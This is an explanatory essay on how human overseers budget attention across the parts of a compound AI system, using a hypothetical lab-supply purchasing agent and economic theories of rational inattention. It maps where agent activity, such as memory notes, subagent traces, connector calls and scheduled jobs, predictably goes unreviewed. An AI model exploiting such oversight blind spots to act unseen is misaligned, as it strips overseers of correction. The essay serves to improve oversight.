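# Which parts of a compound AI system human overseers neglect, and how to budget their attention

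## The parts of a compound AI system and what an overseer sees of each

A compound AI system does its work through several interacting parts, such as models, tools, memory and automated processes. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) popularised the term and argued that the best AI results increasingly came from systems with several components rather than from one model. Databricks' *Compound AI Systems* defines the term just as broadly, as any set of interacting components that together tackle an AI task. The term therefore covers both a chatbot with a search function and a company-wide system that runs day and night.

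The overseer of such a system is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what it does wrong, called a reviewer while inspecting something in particular. Testing before release cannot replace the overseer, because much of the models' behaviour is determined only as they run. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent by four elements: a goal, a generator of courses of action, a memory that persists between interactions, and an interface of possible actions and observations. An agent's course of action does not exist until the agent has a goal and a situation, so an engineer cannot read it in advance like a fixed program, and somebody has to look at what the agent did.

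### One task from request to result

A hypothetical company distributes laboratory supplies and uses a compound AI system for its purchasing. The purchasing manager is the overseer. The maker of a popular pipette has raised its price by 12 percent, so a buyer asks the system to find an alternative and draft a recommendation.

The request goes to the coordinating model, which divides the work among the other parts and assembles the result. It first writes a plan to look up how many pipettes the company sells, search for other makers, compare them on price, certification and delivery time, and recommend one.

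The coordinating model passes the search to a research subagent. A subagent is a model instance that receives part of a task from another model and reports back to it. This one starts with only the coordinating model's instructions and none of the earlier conversation. It opens some forty web pages and data sheets, then sends back half a page. It does not send back its trace, which is the record of its steps, tool calls and stated reasons.

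The coordinating model gets the sales figures through a tool connector, which is software, often from a third party, that lets an agent read data or act on other systems. This connector comes from the vendor of the company's inventory program and can place orders as well as read stock levels. The coordinating model also uses memory, which is the information and standing instructions that the system stores for later tasks. According to one note from April, the company does not accept delivery times above ten days, which rules out two of the five candidate makers. The buyer receives the final output, a two-page recommendation, and approves it.

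At two the next morning, a background job compares stock with sales and reorders low-stock items from the maker the buyer last approved. It places orders up to 500 euros by itself and drafts larger ones. This is a delegated process, meaning work that no person starts or watches each time it runs. Automated graders and monitors are delegated processes too.

Suppose that the April note began as a remark about one urgent order, and the system stored it as a general rule. The recommendation would read well and its sums would be right, but it would leave out the best pipette. The purchasing manager could not find the cause by studying the two pages, because it is in a file that nobody has opened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues more generally that agents make some errors that checking the outputs alone does not reliably catch.

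### Listing the parts

A component is any part of the system that a person can review separately. The purchasing system has six: the plan, the final output, the research subagent's trace, the inventory connector, the memory and the nightly job. How to divide a system into components is partly a matter of judgement. Connectors from different vendors need separate rows, but several subagents with the same instructions and permissions can share one.

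The list should cover everything the system can load or start, since the last session shows only what ran. Finding all of these parts takes some searching. *Create custom subagents* lists five places where a subagent can be defined in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from organisation-wide settings to installed plugins. Claude Code also has built-in subagents, which it starts on its own when a task fits them.

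The overseer then writes down what each component can change. This depends on the component's permissions, which its recent behaviour doesn't reliably show. A guide from Illinois Tech gives the example of a connector whose token grants full access to a user's code repositories, far more than the task requires.

The next two entries are the record that the component leaves and the person responsible for the component. The responsible person is often the hardest entry to fill in. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many hands problem" in which the model provider, the system provider and the company that deploys the system each hold part of the responsibility, and agents widen the gaps between what each of them knows. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale inside a company, for example when an analyst sets up a nightly job and moves to another department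 while the job keeps running.

The last entry is visibility, which has four levels. A record may appear by default during ordinary use, appear only after a click, command or key press, exist only in log files that someone has to find and open outside the normal screen, or be inaccessible to the overseer. The grade applies to the full record. For example, a line saying that the system has saved two notes appears by default, but the notes themselves may not.

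| Component | What it can change | Record it leaves | Who is responsible | Where the full record appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps that follow | A list of steps | Purchasing manager | By default |
| Final output | The buyer's decision | The recommendation | Purchasing manager | By default |
| Research subagent's trace | The facts that reach the recommendation | Pages opened, tool calls, stated reasons | The engineer who wrote its instructions | After a click while it runs, then only in logs |
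| Inventory connector | Stock records and orders | Each call and its answer | The vendor, and the administrator who granted access | Calls after a click; the vendor's own processing nowhere |
| Memory | Every later task | Notes in text files | Nobody so far | After a click |
| Nightly job | Orders up to 500 euros | A status and a trace | The analyst who set it up | Trace after a click |

How visible a component is in this system does not correspond to what it can do. The two components an overseer sees by default have most of their effect through people who read their output. The connector and the nightly job can spend money without anyone reading their output first, and a wrong note in memory can distort every later task.

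### The table against real products

The table is invented and is little evidence on its own, but the documentation of Claude Code as of November 2026 supports most of it. The main exception is the plan. Claude Code presents one for review when the user works in plan mode, so "by default" holds only for people who have chosen that mode.

The screen shows each subagent as a row with its name and a few words about its task. The user can open the full transcript while the subagent runs. Once it finishes successfully, the row disappears, but a command still opens the transcript for 30 seconds. After that, the transcript remains only as a file on disk, so a manager who reviews the morning's work after lunch has to look for it there. Claude Code deletes the file after 30 days unless someone changes the setting. The transcript therefore moves from "after a click" to "only in logs" to "nowhere" as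 time passes.

Asking the coordinating model what happened is a weak substitute. Anthropic explains that a research subagent can go through dozens of files, but only its final message returns to the model that started it. Subagents can also start other subagents, by default up to three layers deep. If a subagent in the bottom layer misreads a page, the error passes through three successive reports before it reaches the main conversation. Docker uses a similar arrangement in an example for its background agents, where the coordinating model dispatches the coding tasks, collects the results and writes the summary.

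Anthropic notes that Claude Code collapses connector calls to a single line such as "Called slack 3 times", which the user can expand with a key press. The third party that operates the server controls what it does between the call and the answer. Anthropic tells users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it. This is sound advice, but it only covers the moment of connection, because Anthropic says a connected server can later change the tools it offers without the user having to disconnect.

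Memory follows the same pattern. By default, Claude Code writes notes for itself in local sessions, and the screen shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories". To read the notes, the user has to open the memory folder. Up to 200 lines from the start of the notes' index load at the start of every conversation. Anthropic exempts the notes from the clean-up that removes old transcripts, so a note can remain after the record of the conversation that produced it is deleted. If the April remark about the urgent order had been saved in such a system, the rule would still apply in June, but the record of where it came from would be gone.

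The nightly job closely resembles what Anthropic now calls scheduled tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes one that starts at 2am, takes the top bug from a list, attempts a fix and opens a draft of the change for others to review. A new scheduled task gets all of the user's connectors unless the user removes some, and its actions on other services appear under that user's name. Anthropic also warns that the status "Succeeded" describes how the session ended, not whether the work got done. An overseer who scans only the statuses each morning can tell that nothing crashed, but has to open the transcripts to find a blocked network request or a missing tool.

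Dreadnode's agent interface makes a similar choice. Its standard view collapses the model's reasoning and long tool results into summaries, and Dreadnode suggests expanding them when something has gone wrong. Anthropic says Claude Code's screen for background sessions lets the user see their state at a glance and step in when one needs attention. Both designs are reasonable for a person with other work to do, but with either one the user usually looks closely only after seeing a symptom, and the missing pipette produces none.

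### How much fits into an hour

An overseer may not have time to open everything. Suppose the purchasing system handles 20 requests a day, and the manager has one hour a day to review them and reads 250 words a minute. That is a comfortable pace for plain prose but an optimistic one for logs. The word counts below are also assumptions.

| Component | Words per day | Minutes to read |
|---|---|---|
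| Plans (20 × 300 words) | 6,000 | 24 |
| Final outputs (20 × 700) | 14,000 | 56 |
| Research subagent's traces (20 × 20,000) | 400,000 | 1,600 |
| Connector calls and answers (20 × 3,000) | 60,000 | 240 |
| Memory, read in full | 2,000 | 8 |
| Nightly job's trace | 20,000 | 80 |
| Total | 502,000 | 2,008 |

The day's record takes about 33.5 hours to read, so the manager can cover 3 percent of it in an hour. The plans and final outputs, which are already on the screen, take 80 minutes by themselves. If the manager read twice as fast and the system wrote half as much, an hour would still cover only 12 percent. Checking the record, such as opening a data sheet to see whether the subagent quoted it correctly, would take additional time.

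Real traces can be much longer than the ones in the table. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample log entry from a subagent that had filled 167,189 tokens of its working context. A token is a fragment of text, roughly three-quarters of a word, so this is about 125,000 words, or more than eight hours of reading. The entry is there to illustrate a file format and doesn't represent an average. But Claude Code lets 20 subagents run at once by default and sets no limit on the total in a session. Twenty traces of that size would take a reader four working weeks.

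Foster treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention and thinks that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but not with hundreds. By the figures above, detailed supervision becomes difficult much sooner, because reviewing the plan, trace, connector calls and output of a single request takes 96 minutes. The material is hard to follow as well as long. An overseer would have to track the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the values it passes to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other modules. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this material is dense, arrives fast and is scattered across components that can change or disappear.

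Software can do some of the reading by searching a trace for a phrase, comparing a summary with the raw log, or flagging a suspicious line in a subagent's report. This lets reviewers cover more in the same time. But they must already suspect something to know what to search for, and an automated monitor is another delegated process with its own record, which they might not read.

The purchasing manager, however conscientious, will therefore leave most of the record unread. This need not be a failure, since most of those forty web pages were probably fine and reading every trace would cost more than the pipettes. But it matters a great deal whether the skipping is random. A manager who skipped at random would eventually look at every component, but if the skipping follows a pattern, some components may never be reviewed, either because reviewing them doesn't seem worth the effort or because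 the manager inspects something easier instead. The memory file affects every request and would take eight minutes to read, a tenth of the time for one research trace, but it will still go unread if it is among the parts that a reviewer with limited time predictably skips. Whether skipping a component matters depends on what it can do while no one is reviewing it.

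## Predicting which parts a limited reviewer will skip

Rational inattention is an economic theory of what people choose to learn when they cannot take in everything. It holds that they ignore information whose value doesn't justify the effort of attending to it. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled a person whose actions can respond to the world only through a channel of limited capacity, much as a telephone line carries only so much data per second. The limit applies even though the information may be free and in plain view. The purchasing manager is in this position, since most of the system's record is a click or a log file away but the manager has only an hour.

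*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the research that followed. In the theory, people often cannot avoid mistakes, but they can choose which ones to guard against. A manager who reads every recommendation and never opens the memory file has accepted a higher risk of missing errors in the file to lower the risk of missing them in the recommendations. The theory predicts this choice from what is at stake in each component, how uncertain the manager is about it and how hard it is to read.

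### Information and its price

The theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty. Learning how a fair coin landed, for example, removes one bit of uncertainty. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, uncertainty depends only on the variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value. Reducing the variance from s to v takes ½·ln(s/v) units of information, where ln is the natural logarithm. Cutting the variance to a quarter takes 0.69 units, which equals one bit. Cutting it to a quarter again takes another 0.69 units but removes only a quarter as much variance, so each further reduction of the same absolute size takes more information than the last.

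To apply this to a compound AI system, suppose that each component deviates by some unknown amount from what it should be doing. The nightly job might order too much, for instance. Five quantities then matter:

- The stake, w, is the loss from each unit of variance that remains after the review.
- The believed variance, s, is how uncertain the reviewer feels about the component before looking.
- The remaining variance, v, is what is left after looking. It can't be larger than s.
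- The relative reading cost, c, is the effort it takes to get one unit of information from the component.
- The price of attention, λ, is the same for all components and rises when the reviewer has less time.

The reviewer chooses v for each component so as to minimise the sum, over all components, of

w·v + λ·c·½·ln(s/v)

The first term is the expected loss from what the reviewer still doesn't know. The second is the cost of finding out.

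### The attention threshold

Reading a little more of a component lowers v slightly. Each unit of variance removed saves w and costs λ·c/(2v), which is the rate at which the second term grows as v falls. Since v is in the denominator, reading gets more expensive the more the reviewer already knows. It pays to continue until the cost equals the saving, which happens at

v = λ·c/(2w)

This value is the attention threshold. If s is at or below it, even a first glance takes more attention than it is worth to the reviewer, so the best choice is not to look at all, which leaves v equal to s.

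Maćkowiak and colleagues derive the same rule for a manager who sets a price without knowing the state of the market. Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, solves the problem for any number of unknowns, with a λ equal to half the λ used here. Again, the unknowns that get attention end up with a variance determined by their weight and λ, and the others keep the variance they had. Fulton has to impose the condition on the others as a constraint, because without it the reviewer could save effort by forgetting what they already know about unimportant components.

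Under this rule, a reviewer gives no attention to a component below the threshold, whether it is just below or far below. A manager who has never opened a file therefore can't tell from this alone whether the decision to skip it was close. The final variance of an attended component doesn't depend on s, so a reviewer who feels more uncertain about a component reads more of it but stops at the same level of accuracy.

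### Six components, two of them read

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule in the purchasing system. With λ = 2, the threshold is c/w. The attention column gives the units of information the manager acquires, and the last column gives the units the manager would acquire if the believed variances were correct.

| Component | Stake w | Believed variance s | Reading cost c | Threshold c/w | Attention | Attention with true beliefs |
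|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Final output | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Research subagent's trace | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Nightly job | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventory connector | 4 | 0.1 (true value 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Memory | 5 | 0.1 (true value 1) | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

The manager learns most about the plan because it is short and clear. Reading the plan also takes less effort than reading the final output (0.45 against 0.69), where effort is attention multiplied by reading difficulty. The trace has the same stake and believed variance as the plan but gets no attention, because each unit of information takes eight times as much effort to read. The nightly job is as easy to read as the final output, but too little is at stake, given the remaining uncertainty, to justify reading it.

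The connector and memory go unread for a different reason. Both have high stakes and take ordinary effort to read, but the manager believes they hardly vary, because the connector has worked for months and the memory file is a list of settled rules. A manager who knew the true variances would give memory more attention than the final output. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't require correct beliefs, and that wrong ones do additional damage by misdirecting attention. A manager who never opens the memory file is also unlikely to discover that the belief is wrong.

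Giving the manager more time helps surprisingly little. Suppose the company relieves the manager of other work and λ falls. The manager starts reviewing the nightly job when λ drops below 1.6, the trace below 1.5, memory below 1, and the connector below 0.8. At λ = 1, the manager's total effort has risen from 1.14 to 2.71, but memory, which has the highest stake of the six parts, still gets none of it. Correcting the manager's belief would have put memory on the reading list at the original λ.

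Adding work has the opposite effect when the total supply of attention is fixed. Fulton shows that a higher stake in one component then takes attention from the others, whereas it leaves their attention unchanged if each extra unit of attention is equally burdensome. An hour a day is closer to a fixed supply. If the manager also had to check the final outputs of a second, identical system with the same total effort of 1.14, λ would rise to about 3.5. Attention to the plan would fall from 0.90 to 0.62, and each set of outputs would get 0.42. The four unread components would be further from their thresholds.

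### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that reading one component reveals nothing about another. Fulton questions this common assumption and shows that without it, people direct their attention to combinations of unknowns. In the purchasing system, the April note about delivery times affects every recommendation, so the recommendations contain indirect evidence about memory. A manager who noticed that no recommended maker takes more than ten days to deliver might suspect a rule and look for it.

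Assigning each component its own reading effort is also an addition to the theory. In the theory's pure form, a unit of information takes the same effort to get wherever it comes from. That assumption is reasonable for someone who can ask any question and get a direct answer, but not for someone who has to find a transcript on disk and read 20,000 words of it.

Reviewers also tend to glance at many things before reading a few. *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) models this as quick screening of K records followed by more laborious verification of B of them. Part of the information gained comes from picking records blindly. The rest grows with the square root of J·K·B, where J measures how much screening reveals about which records are worth verifying. Even a weak screen can help a great deal if it covers enough records, but if J is zero, the second part disappears however many records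 the reviewer scans. A line such as "Saved 2 memories" looks the same whether the notes are right or wrong, so a manager could scan a thousand such lines and be no closer to finding the April note.

Maćkowiak and colleagues treat this minimisation problem as an "as-if" model, meaning that a purchasing manager can act as if solving it without doing the calculation. They think it fits best when people make similar decisions repeatedly and have learned where to look, and they doubt that it describes a driver's attention when the car in front has a puncture and spins out of control. Daily review of 20 similar requests is close to the case the model fits best, unlike the first hour of an unfamiliar incident.

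### Tests of the theory

The most basic prediction is that people look harder when more is at stake. Caplin, Martin and colleagues reanalysed several laboratory experiments on this point in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025). In Dean and Neligh's experiment, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, each of which raised the chance of a cash prize. Participants were right 67 percent of the time for 5 points, 71 percent for 40, 72 percent for 70 and 75 percent for 95. Accuracy rose with the reward, as predicted, but a reward 19 times as large raised it by only eight percentage points.

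Caplin and colleagues found the same pattern when people counted balls or identified the most common shape in a display. These results count against the version of the theory in which a person's total capacity is fixed, because better pay would then have made no difference in a single task. But better pay made no clear difference when people judged the size of an angle. The researchers suggest that extra effort doesn't improve performance on some tasks. This is probably true of some review tasks too. For example, a reviewer who studies a two-page recommendation for an hour won't learn about a pipette it doesn't mention.

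The evidence supports the exact formula less well. Telling 49 red balls from 51 is obviously harder than telling 10 from 90, but the standard measure of information treats the two tasks as equally easy. Maćkowiak and colleagues report that other cost functions often explain laboratory choices better, especially in tasks of perception, although many of the qualitative predictions still hold under them. An overseer should therefore treat the 0.90 and 0.69 in the table as a ranking, not as measurements.

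Sales tax allows a test outside the laboratory, because American shops usually add it at the till and shoppers tend to overlook it. In an online experiment by Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, 4,223 consumers stated the most they would pay for 20 household products. Some faced no tax, some the standard tax and some triple that. People underreacted less to the triple tax than to the standard tax, as the theory predicts. But the average would also improve if everybody paid slightly more attention, so it doesn't establish that individuals have a threshold. *Left-Digit Bias* (2026) uses the same experiment to test for thresholds directly, because ordinary sales data allow only a weak test of whether demand jumps at whole-number prices.

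A field experiment that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe shows the role of prior beliefs most clearly. Bartoš and colleagues answered job and apartment advertisements with fictitious applications and recorded whether the recipients opened a link to learn more. Employers, who reject most applicants, paid less attention to applicants from a negatively stereotyped group. Landlords, who accept most applicants, paid more attention to them. In both cases people looked where the information was most likely to change their decision. A manager who approves nearly everything, like the landlords, would be expected to look hardest at whatever seems suspect. Memory doesn't seem suspect, so the experiment supports the prediction that it will go unread.

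People sometimes avoid looking when they expect bad news, even though bad news would often be more useful than good news. Investors log into their accounts less after the market falls, and people check their bank balance more when they expect it to be high. An overseer may likewise put off opening a component that is likely to need hours of repairs.

*Attention and Social Learning* reports a 2026 experiment that paired participants with peers who had either high or low incentives to pay attention. Someone who can learn from a careful peer should make less effort, but participants with highly motivated peers spent longer on the task, by a statistically significant margin. Standard versions of rational inattention can't explain this. These participants may have got used to working hard, because they had also faced high incentives in their practice rounds. If the result holds up, adding an attentive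 second reviewer may not make the first one careless, even though simply weighing effort against benefit suggests it would.

Evidence about AI agents is more recent and mostly self-reported. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described adjusting their oversight to the perceived stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI, which correspond closely to w, λ and s. They also mentioned their interest in the task, which the formula omits, and some accounts suggested that people had reduced their oversight without noticing it at the time, which is hard to call a choice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision and reports a study in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error became more salient. But nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents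 that work for long periods.

### Other theories of attention

*A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014) offers a close alternative, in which a person simplifies the world by giving each factor an attention weight m between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the person uses the factor's true value, and at m = 0 they use a default, typically the value they expect on average. In between, they adjust part of the way from the default to the true value. A manager with m = 0 for memory would thus act as though the notes contained what they normally contain.

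Sparsity and rational inattention give very similar answers in the bell-curve case above, including complete inattention to some components. One difference is that Gabaix's model starts from a given list of factors, whereas a rationally inattentive person can look for any combination of them, such as the difference between two prices. Dividing the purchasing system into different components could therefore change which parts sparsity predicts an overseer will neglect, but it would not change the prediction under the pure form of rational inattention. Gabaix also criticises the approach Sims introduced because it doesn't let inattention vary by source, which the reading cost c allows here.

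In Gabaix's model, the threshold depends on the effort that attention takes, which is proportional to m raised to some power. If that power is 2, the first bit of attention takes almost no effort, so a person gives at least a little to everything that matters. A person neglects something completely only if even a first glance takes real effort. Glancing at a plan on the screen takes hardly any, but if a transcript exists only in a log file, the manager has to find the file first.

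Salience theory holds that people give too much weight to features that contrast strongly with their surroundings and too little to the rest. *The Economics of Attention* (Loewenstein and Wojtowicz, 2023) reviews it alongside the two cost-based theories and describes the psychology behind all three. Some attention is bottom-up, attracted automatically by properties of a stimulus, and some is top-down, directed by goals, memories and beliefs. Feelings such as boredom and curiosity also direct attention, which may be why the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* mentioned interest. Boredom may lead a reviewer to skip a long log file even when it is important.

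Loewenstein and Wojtowicz also question whether attention is a single resource that is equally scarce in every use. They cite a 1957 experiment in which listeners could follow only one of two passages played to different ears, but had little trouble following one passage at double speed. The number of streams limited them more than the amount of speech. An overseer may therefore find it much harder to watch five subagents work at once than to read the same number of words from one, though the formula does not distinguish between the two.

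SEEV, a model from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), predicts where people look from the salience of each area, the effort of looking there, the expectancy of finding something new and the value of what they might find. Effort, expectancy and value correspond roughly to c, s and w, and SEEV adds salience. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report that SEEV's predictions of how pilots would divide their attention in a simulated 747 cockpit had a correlation of 0.85 with how the pilots actually divided it.

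An extended version predicts whether people notice unexpected events. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) compared it with 25 flight simulator studies and found a correlation of 0.73 between predicted and actual miss rates. Pilots missed 48 percent of events that were the first surprise of the experiment and 29 percent of later ones, which fits the idea that people find what they expect. But they improved only on events outside the window, where the miss rate fell from 50 to 23 percent. For events on the cockpit instruments, it stayed at 41 percent. Pilots are told to spend more than half their time looking outside, so one surprise seems to have made them more alert mainly where they were already looking. A manager who catches an error in a final output may likewise read the next outputs more carefully without thinking to check the system's memory.

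### Where the predictions differ for agent oversight

All of these theories can explain why the April note goes unread, but they predict that different changes to the system would get someone to read it, or to open the trace and the nightly job.

| Change to the purchasing system | Rational inattention and sparsity | Salience theory | SEEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line "Saved 2 memories" turns orange, with no new content | No change | More attention to memory | More attention to memory |
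| The manager learns that earlier notes were wrong, but the screen looks the same | More attention to memory if the believed variance now exceeds the threshold | No change | More attention to memory |
| The nightly job's limit rises from 500 to 5,000 euros, and the manager knows it | More attention to the job if the higher stake takes it over the threshold | No change unless the larger orders stand out | More attention to the job |
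| A command opens the trace directly, so the manager no longer has to search the logs | More attention to the trace if the reading cost falls far enough | No change | More attention to the trace |

The orange line distinguishes the theories best, because it changes nothing that a calculation of effort would include. If managers open the memory file more often afterwards, salience matters in its own right, unless the colour just made the line easier to find. The cockpit results make such an effect plausible, but they come from displays that pilots could see by moving their eyes, and colour can't draw attention to a file that never appears on the screen.

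The theories also differ on gradual improvements. In the example, reducing the effort of reading the trace by 20 percent would change nothing under rational inattention, because the effort has to fall from 4 to below 3 before the manager opens the trace at all. SEEV would predict a small increase in attention straight away. Developers who supervise software agents may follow neither theory exactly, since *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they settled for review that seemed good enough. A manager who does the same may not notice that a trace has become easier to read.

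The cost-based formula is useful for a first prediction because an overseer can fill in its terms from the list of components. The overseer can then correct the prediction for salience. A failed nightly job with a red status will probably get more attention than its stakes warrant, and a job that ordered the wrong pipettes but is marked "Succeeded" will probably get less.

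## When neglect is justified and when it does harm

Leaving a component unread is often the right choice. In the purchasing example, skipping the research subagent's trace carries an expected loss of 3. Reading enough of the trace to cut that loss to 0.75 would take attention worth 5.5, so the manager is better off skipping it. The company is too, if the manager has correctly judged the stake, the uncertainty and the attention needed to read the trace.

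Neglecting a component does harm when reviewing it would prevent more loss than the same effort spent elsewhere. In the example, the first bit of effort spent on an unread component prevents loss at a rate of 2·w·s/c, where w is the stake, s is the uncertainty and c is the effort of reading. The manager stops reading plans and final outputs when their rate falls to 2, so a component that starts below 2 can stay unread. The manager estimates memory's rate at 1, but it is actually 10. The first minutes spent on memory would therefore prevent five times as much loss as the last minutes spent on final outputs.

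A manager may make such a mistake because of wrong beliefs. Other possible reasons are that the manager sees a component's work only after someone has corrected it, has to put effort into a review that mainly benefits the company, or stops looking because an AI has already given advice.

### Beliefs that experience doesn't correct

The manager may never learn that memory matters, even after a few hundred recommendations. *Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2014) explains why. In its model, a person predicts an outcome from several factors and always notices some of them. They notice another factor only if they think the probability that it matters is above a cutoff, which is higher for busier people. Below the cutoff, they don't register the factor and can't recall it later. They therefore get no evidence to change their belief, and they ignore the factor again next time.

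Suppose the manager sees a 10 percent chance that the notes in memory affect the recommendations, and is busy enough to ignore anything below 30 percent. After a thousand recommendations, the manager will still put the chance at 10 percent. This cutoff differs from the attention threshold in rational inattention because it depends only on whether a factor seems to matter, not on how much.

Ignoring a factor can also make people blame the wrong one. In an earlier draft, Schwartzstein (2009) gives the example of a student who meets professors mostly at work and other people more often at leisure. Regardless of occupation, everybody is friendly at leisure and nobody is at work. The student doesn't notice the setting and comes to expect friendliness from 29 percent of professors and 62 percent of others. Similarly, a manager who ignores memory may blame the research subagent for a missing pipette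 and rewrite its instructions, but the April note would still be in memory.

These results assume that people don't think about what they might have failed to notice. A more sophisticated manager could take unexplained variation in the recommendations as a sign that something hidden affects them. Schwartzstein also finds that people do eventually learn if their workload fluctuates, because they notice more on quiet days. But the speed depends on how hard the outcomes are to explain without the missing factor, which isn't the same as how much damage that factor does. The April note could do damage for a long time if its effects look like an ordinary shortage of good suppliers.

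*Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies which mistaken beliefs persist and which ones people discover incidentally, through information they already consider relevant. The manager would discover the note this way if it ruled out every candidate, because the manager does read the recommendations and would see an empty one.

### What made seaweed farmers notice

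Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested this kind of model on seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, who had grown the crop for 18 years on average. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them five or six weeks later. Almost all of the 489 farmers they surveyed could state the length of their lines and the distance between them, but 86 percent could not state the size of their pods, and 87 percent would not guess the best size.

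The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 of these farmers. For 65 of them, they sorted the pods the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, they tested a wider range of weights and compared two distances between pods. By moving from their average pod size to the best one, the median farmer could expect to earn 7 percent more in the first group and 38 percent more in the second. These figures are projected from the trial yields, assuming seaweed prices stay the same. Farmers did much better on the distance between pods, which they had noticed all along. The best distance for 80 percent of them was 15 centimetres, and most were already close to it.

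The farmers had seen all the raw data because they had watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, but a follow-up survey found no significant change in their methods. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of the returns on their own plot, pointed out the best method and talked it through. Two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique was about 16 percentage points higher than the control group's 11 percent, after adjusting for earlier differences. Their pods had grown by about 7 grams relative to the control group's, from an average of 106 grams before the trials.

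The evidence for the 7 grams is fairly weak, because the result is significant only at the 10 percent level and loses even that when the researchers account for fixed differences between farmers. The difference between the farmers' responses before and after the summary is more robust. But every farmer who got the table also got the conversation, so the study can't separate their effects.

Giving an overseer more logs is like giving the farmers the trial without the table. A manager with access to every trace may still learn nothing about memory. Something closer to the farmers' table would list each note in memory, the number of makers it had excluded and the lowest price among those makers. The April note would stand out in that list even to someone who had never thought about memory.

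Hanna and colleagues also explain why these mistakes can be so large. Models of rational inattention usually assume that people know what is worth attending to, so what they lose by ignoring something can't exceed the value of the time and effort they save. If people have to learn what is worth attending to, their losses have no such limit. The manager could lose any amount of money by not spending eight minutes reading the memory file.

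According to the same research, overseers are more likely to overlook something important when they have more components to watch. Suppose each component has a 50 percent chance of being important, and the overseer has an 80 percent chance of recognising each important one, all independently. The chance of overlooking at least one important component is then 47 percent with six components and 88 percent with twenty.

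Experience with a similar technology can mislead people too. Hanna and colleagues retell the case of farmers in northern India who put blankets over their tractors' hoods in cold weather and didn't clean the air filters, possibly because they were used to bullocks. An overseer used to ordinary software, whose settings change only when someone changes them, may likewise assume that an agent's memory doesn't change on its own.

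### Corrections that hide a weak component

Sometimes a manager sees a component's work only after someone else has repaired it. In the purchasing system, the buyer might fix wrong prices in a draft before anyone else sees it. In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) calls this masking and measures it by dividing the success rate after correction by the rate before it.

In Azevedo's example, the component succeeds 66.7 percent of the time and a corrector catches 70 percent of its errors. The corrected success rate is

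0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90

The masking index is 0.90/0.667 = 1.35, so the component looks 35 percent better than it is. A manager who sees only the corrected work will underestimate how uncertain the component is and may stop reviewing it.

The 0.90, which includes the buyer's corrections, is the right figure for judging the work the company currently receives. The 0.667 matters when the company considers a change, such as letting the system place orders without those corrections. One result in three would then be wrong instead of one in ten, and the same would happen if the buyer got tired of correcting prices. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that based an agent's authority on corrected results granted 36 percent too much authority.

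The size of the index can be misleading. The component in the example actually succeeds 80 percent of the time, but Azevedo's calculation lowers this to 66.7 percent because it discounts old evidence. With the 80 percent rate, the index would be 1.18. The index is also close to 1 for any reliable component, even when the corrector hides most of its errors. If a component succeeds 98 percent of the time and the corrector again catches 70 percent of the errors, the index is only 1.01. For such a component, it is more useful to compare the error rates directly, which are 2 percent before correction and 0.6 percent after.

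Masking tends to get worse along a chain of components. Each one receives imperfect work from the one before, so it fails more often and leaves more to correct. In a simulated chain of five, the index rose from 1.77 at the first component to 2.20 at the last. All of these results come from simulations that share the theory's assumptions, including a fixed catch rate and outcomes that are simply right or wrong. But the arithmetic of masking doesn't depend on the simulations, and neither does Azevedo's main recommendation, to record results before and after correction wherever one component hands work to another. In the purchasing system, this would mean keeping the first draft of each recommendation and the version the buyer approves.

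### When the reviewer pays and the company benefits

Suppose a close reading of a recommendation takes the manager five minutes, or 4 euros of salary, and one recommendation in a hundred contains an error that would cost the company 2,000 euros. If a close reading catches half of these errors, it saves 10 euros on average, so the company should want the manager to do it. But the manager makes the effort and gets little of the saving, so skipping the close reading may be sensible for the manager even though it harms the company.

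Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that this problem gets worse as AI improves, and call it the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, a reviewer who checks nothing still hands in good work almost every time, so paying for good work gives the reviewer little reason to check. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation may respond by adopting less AI, accepting occasional failures or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to check.

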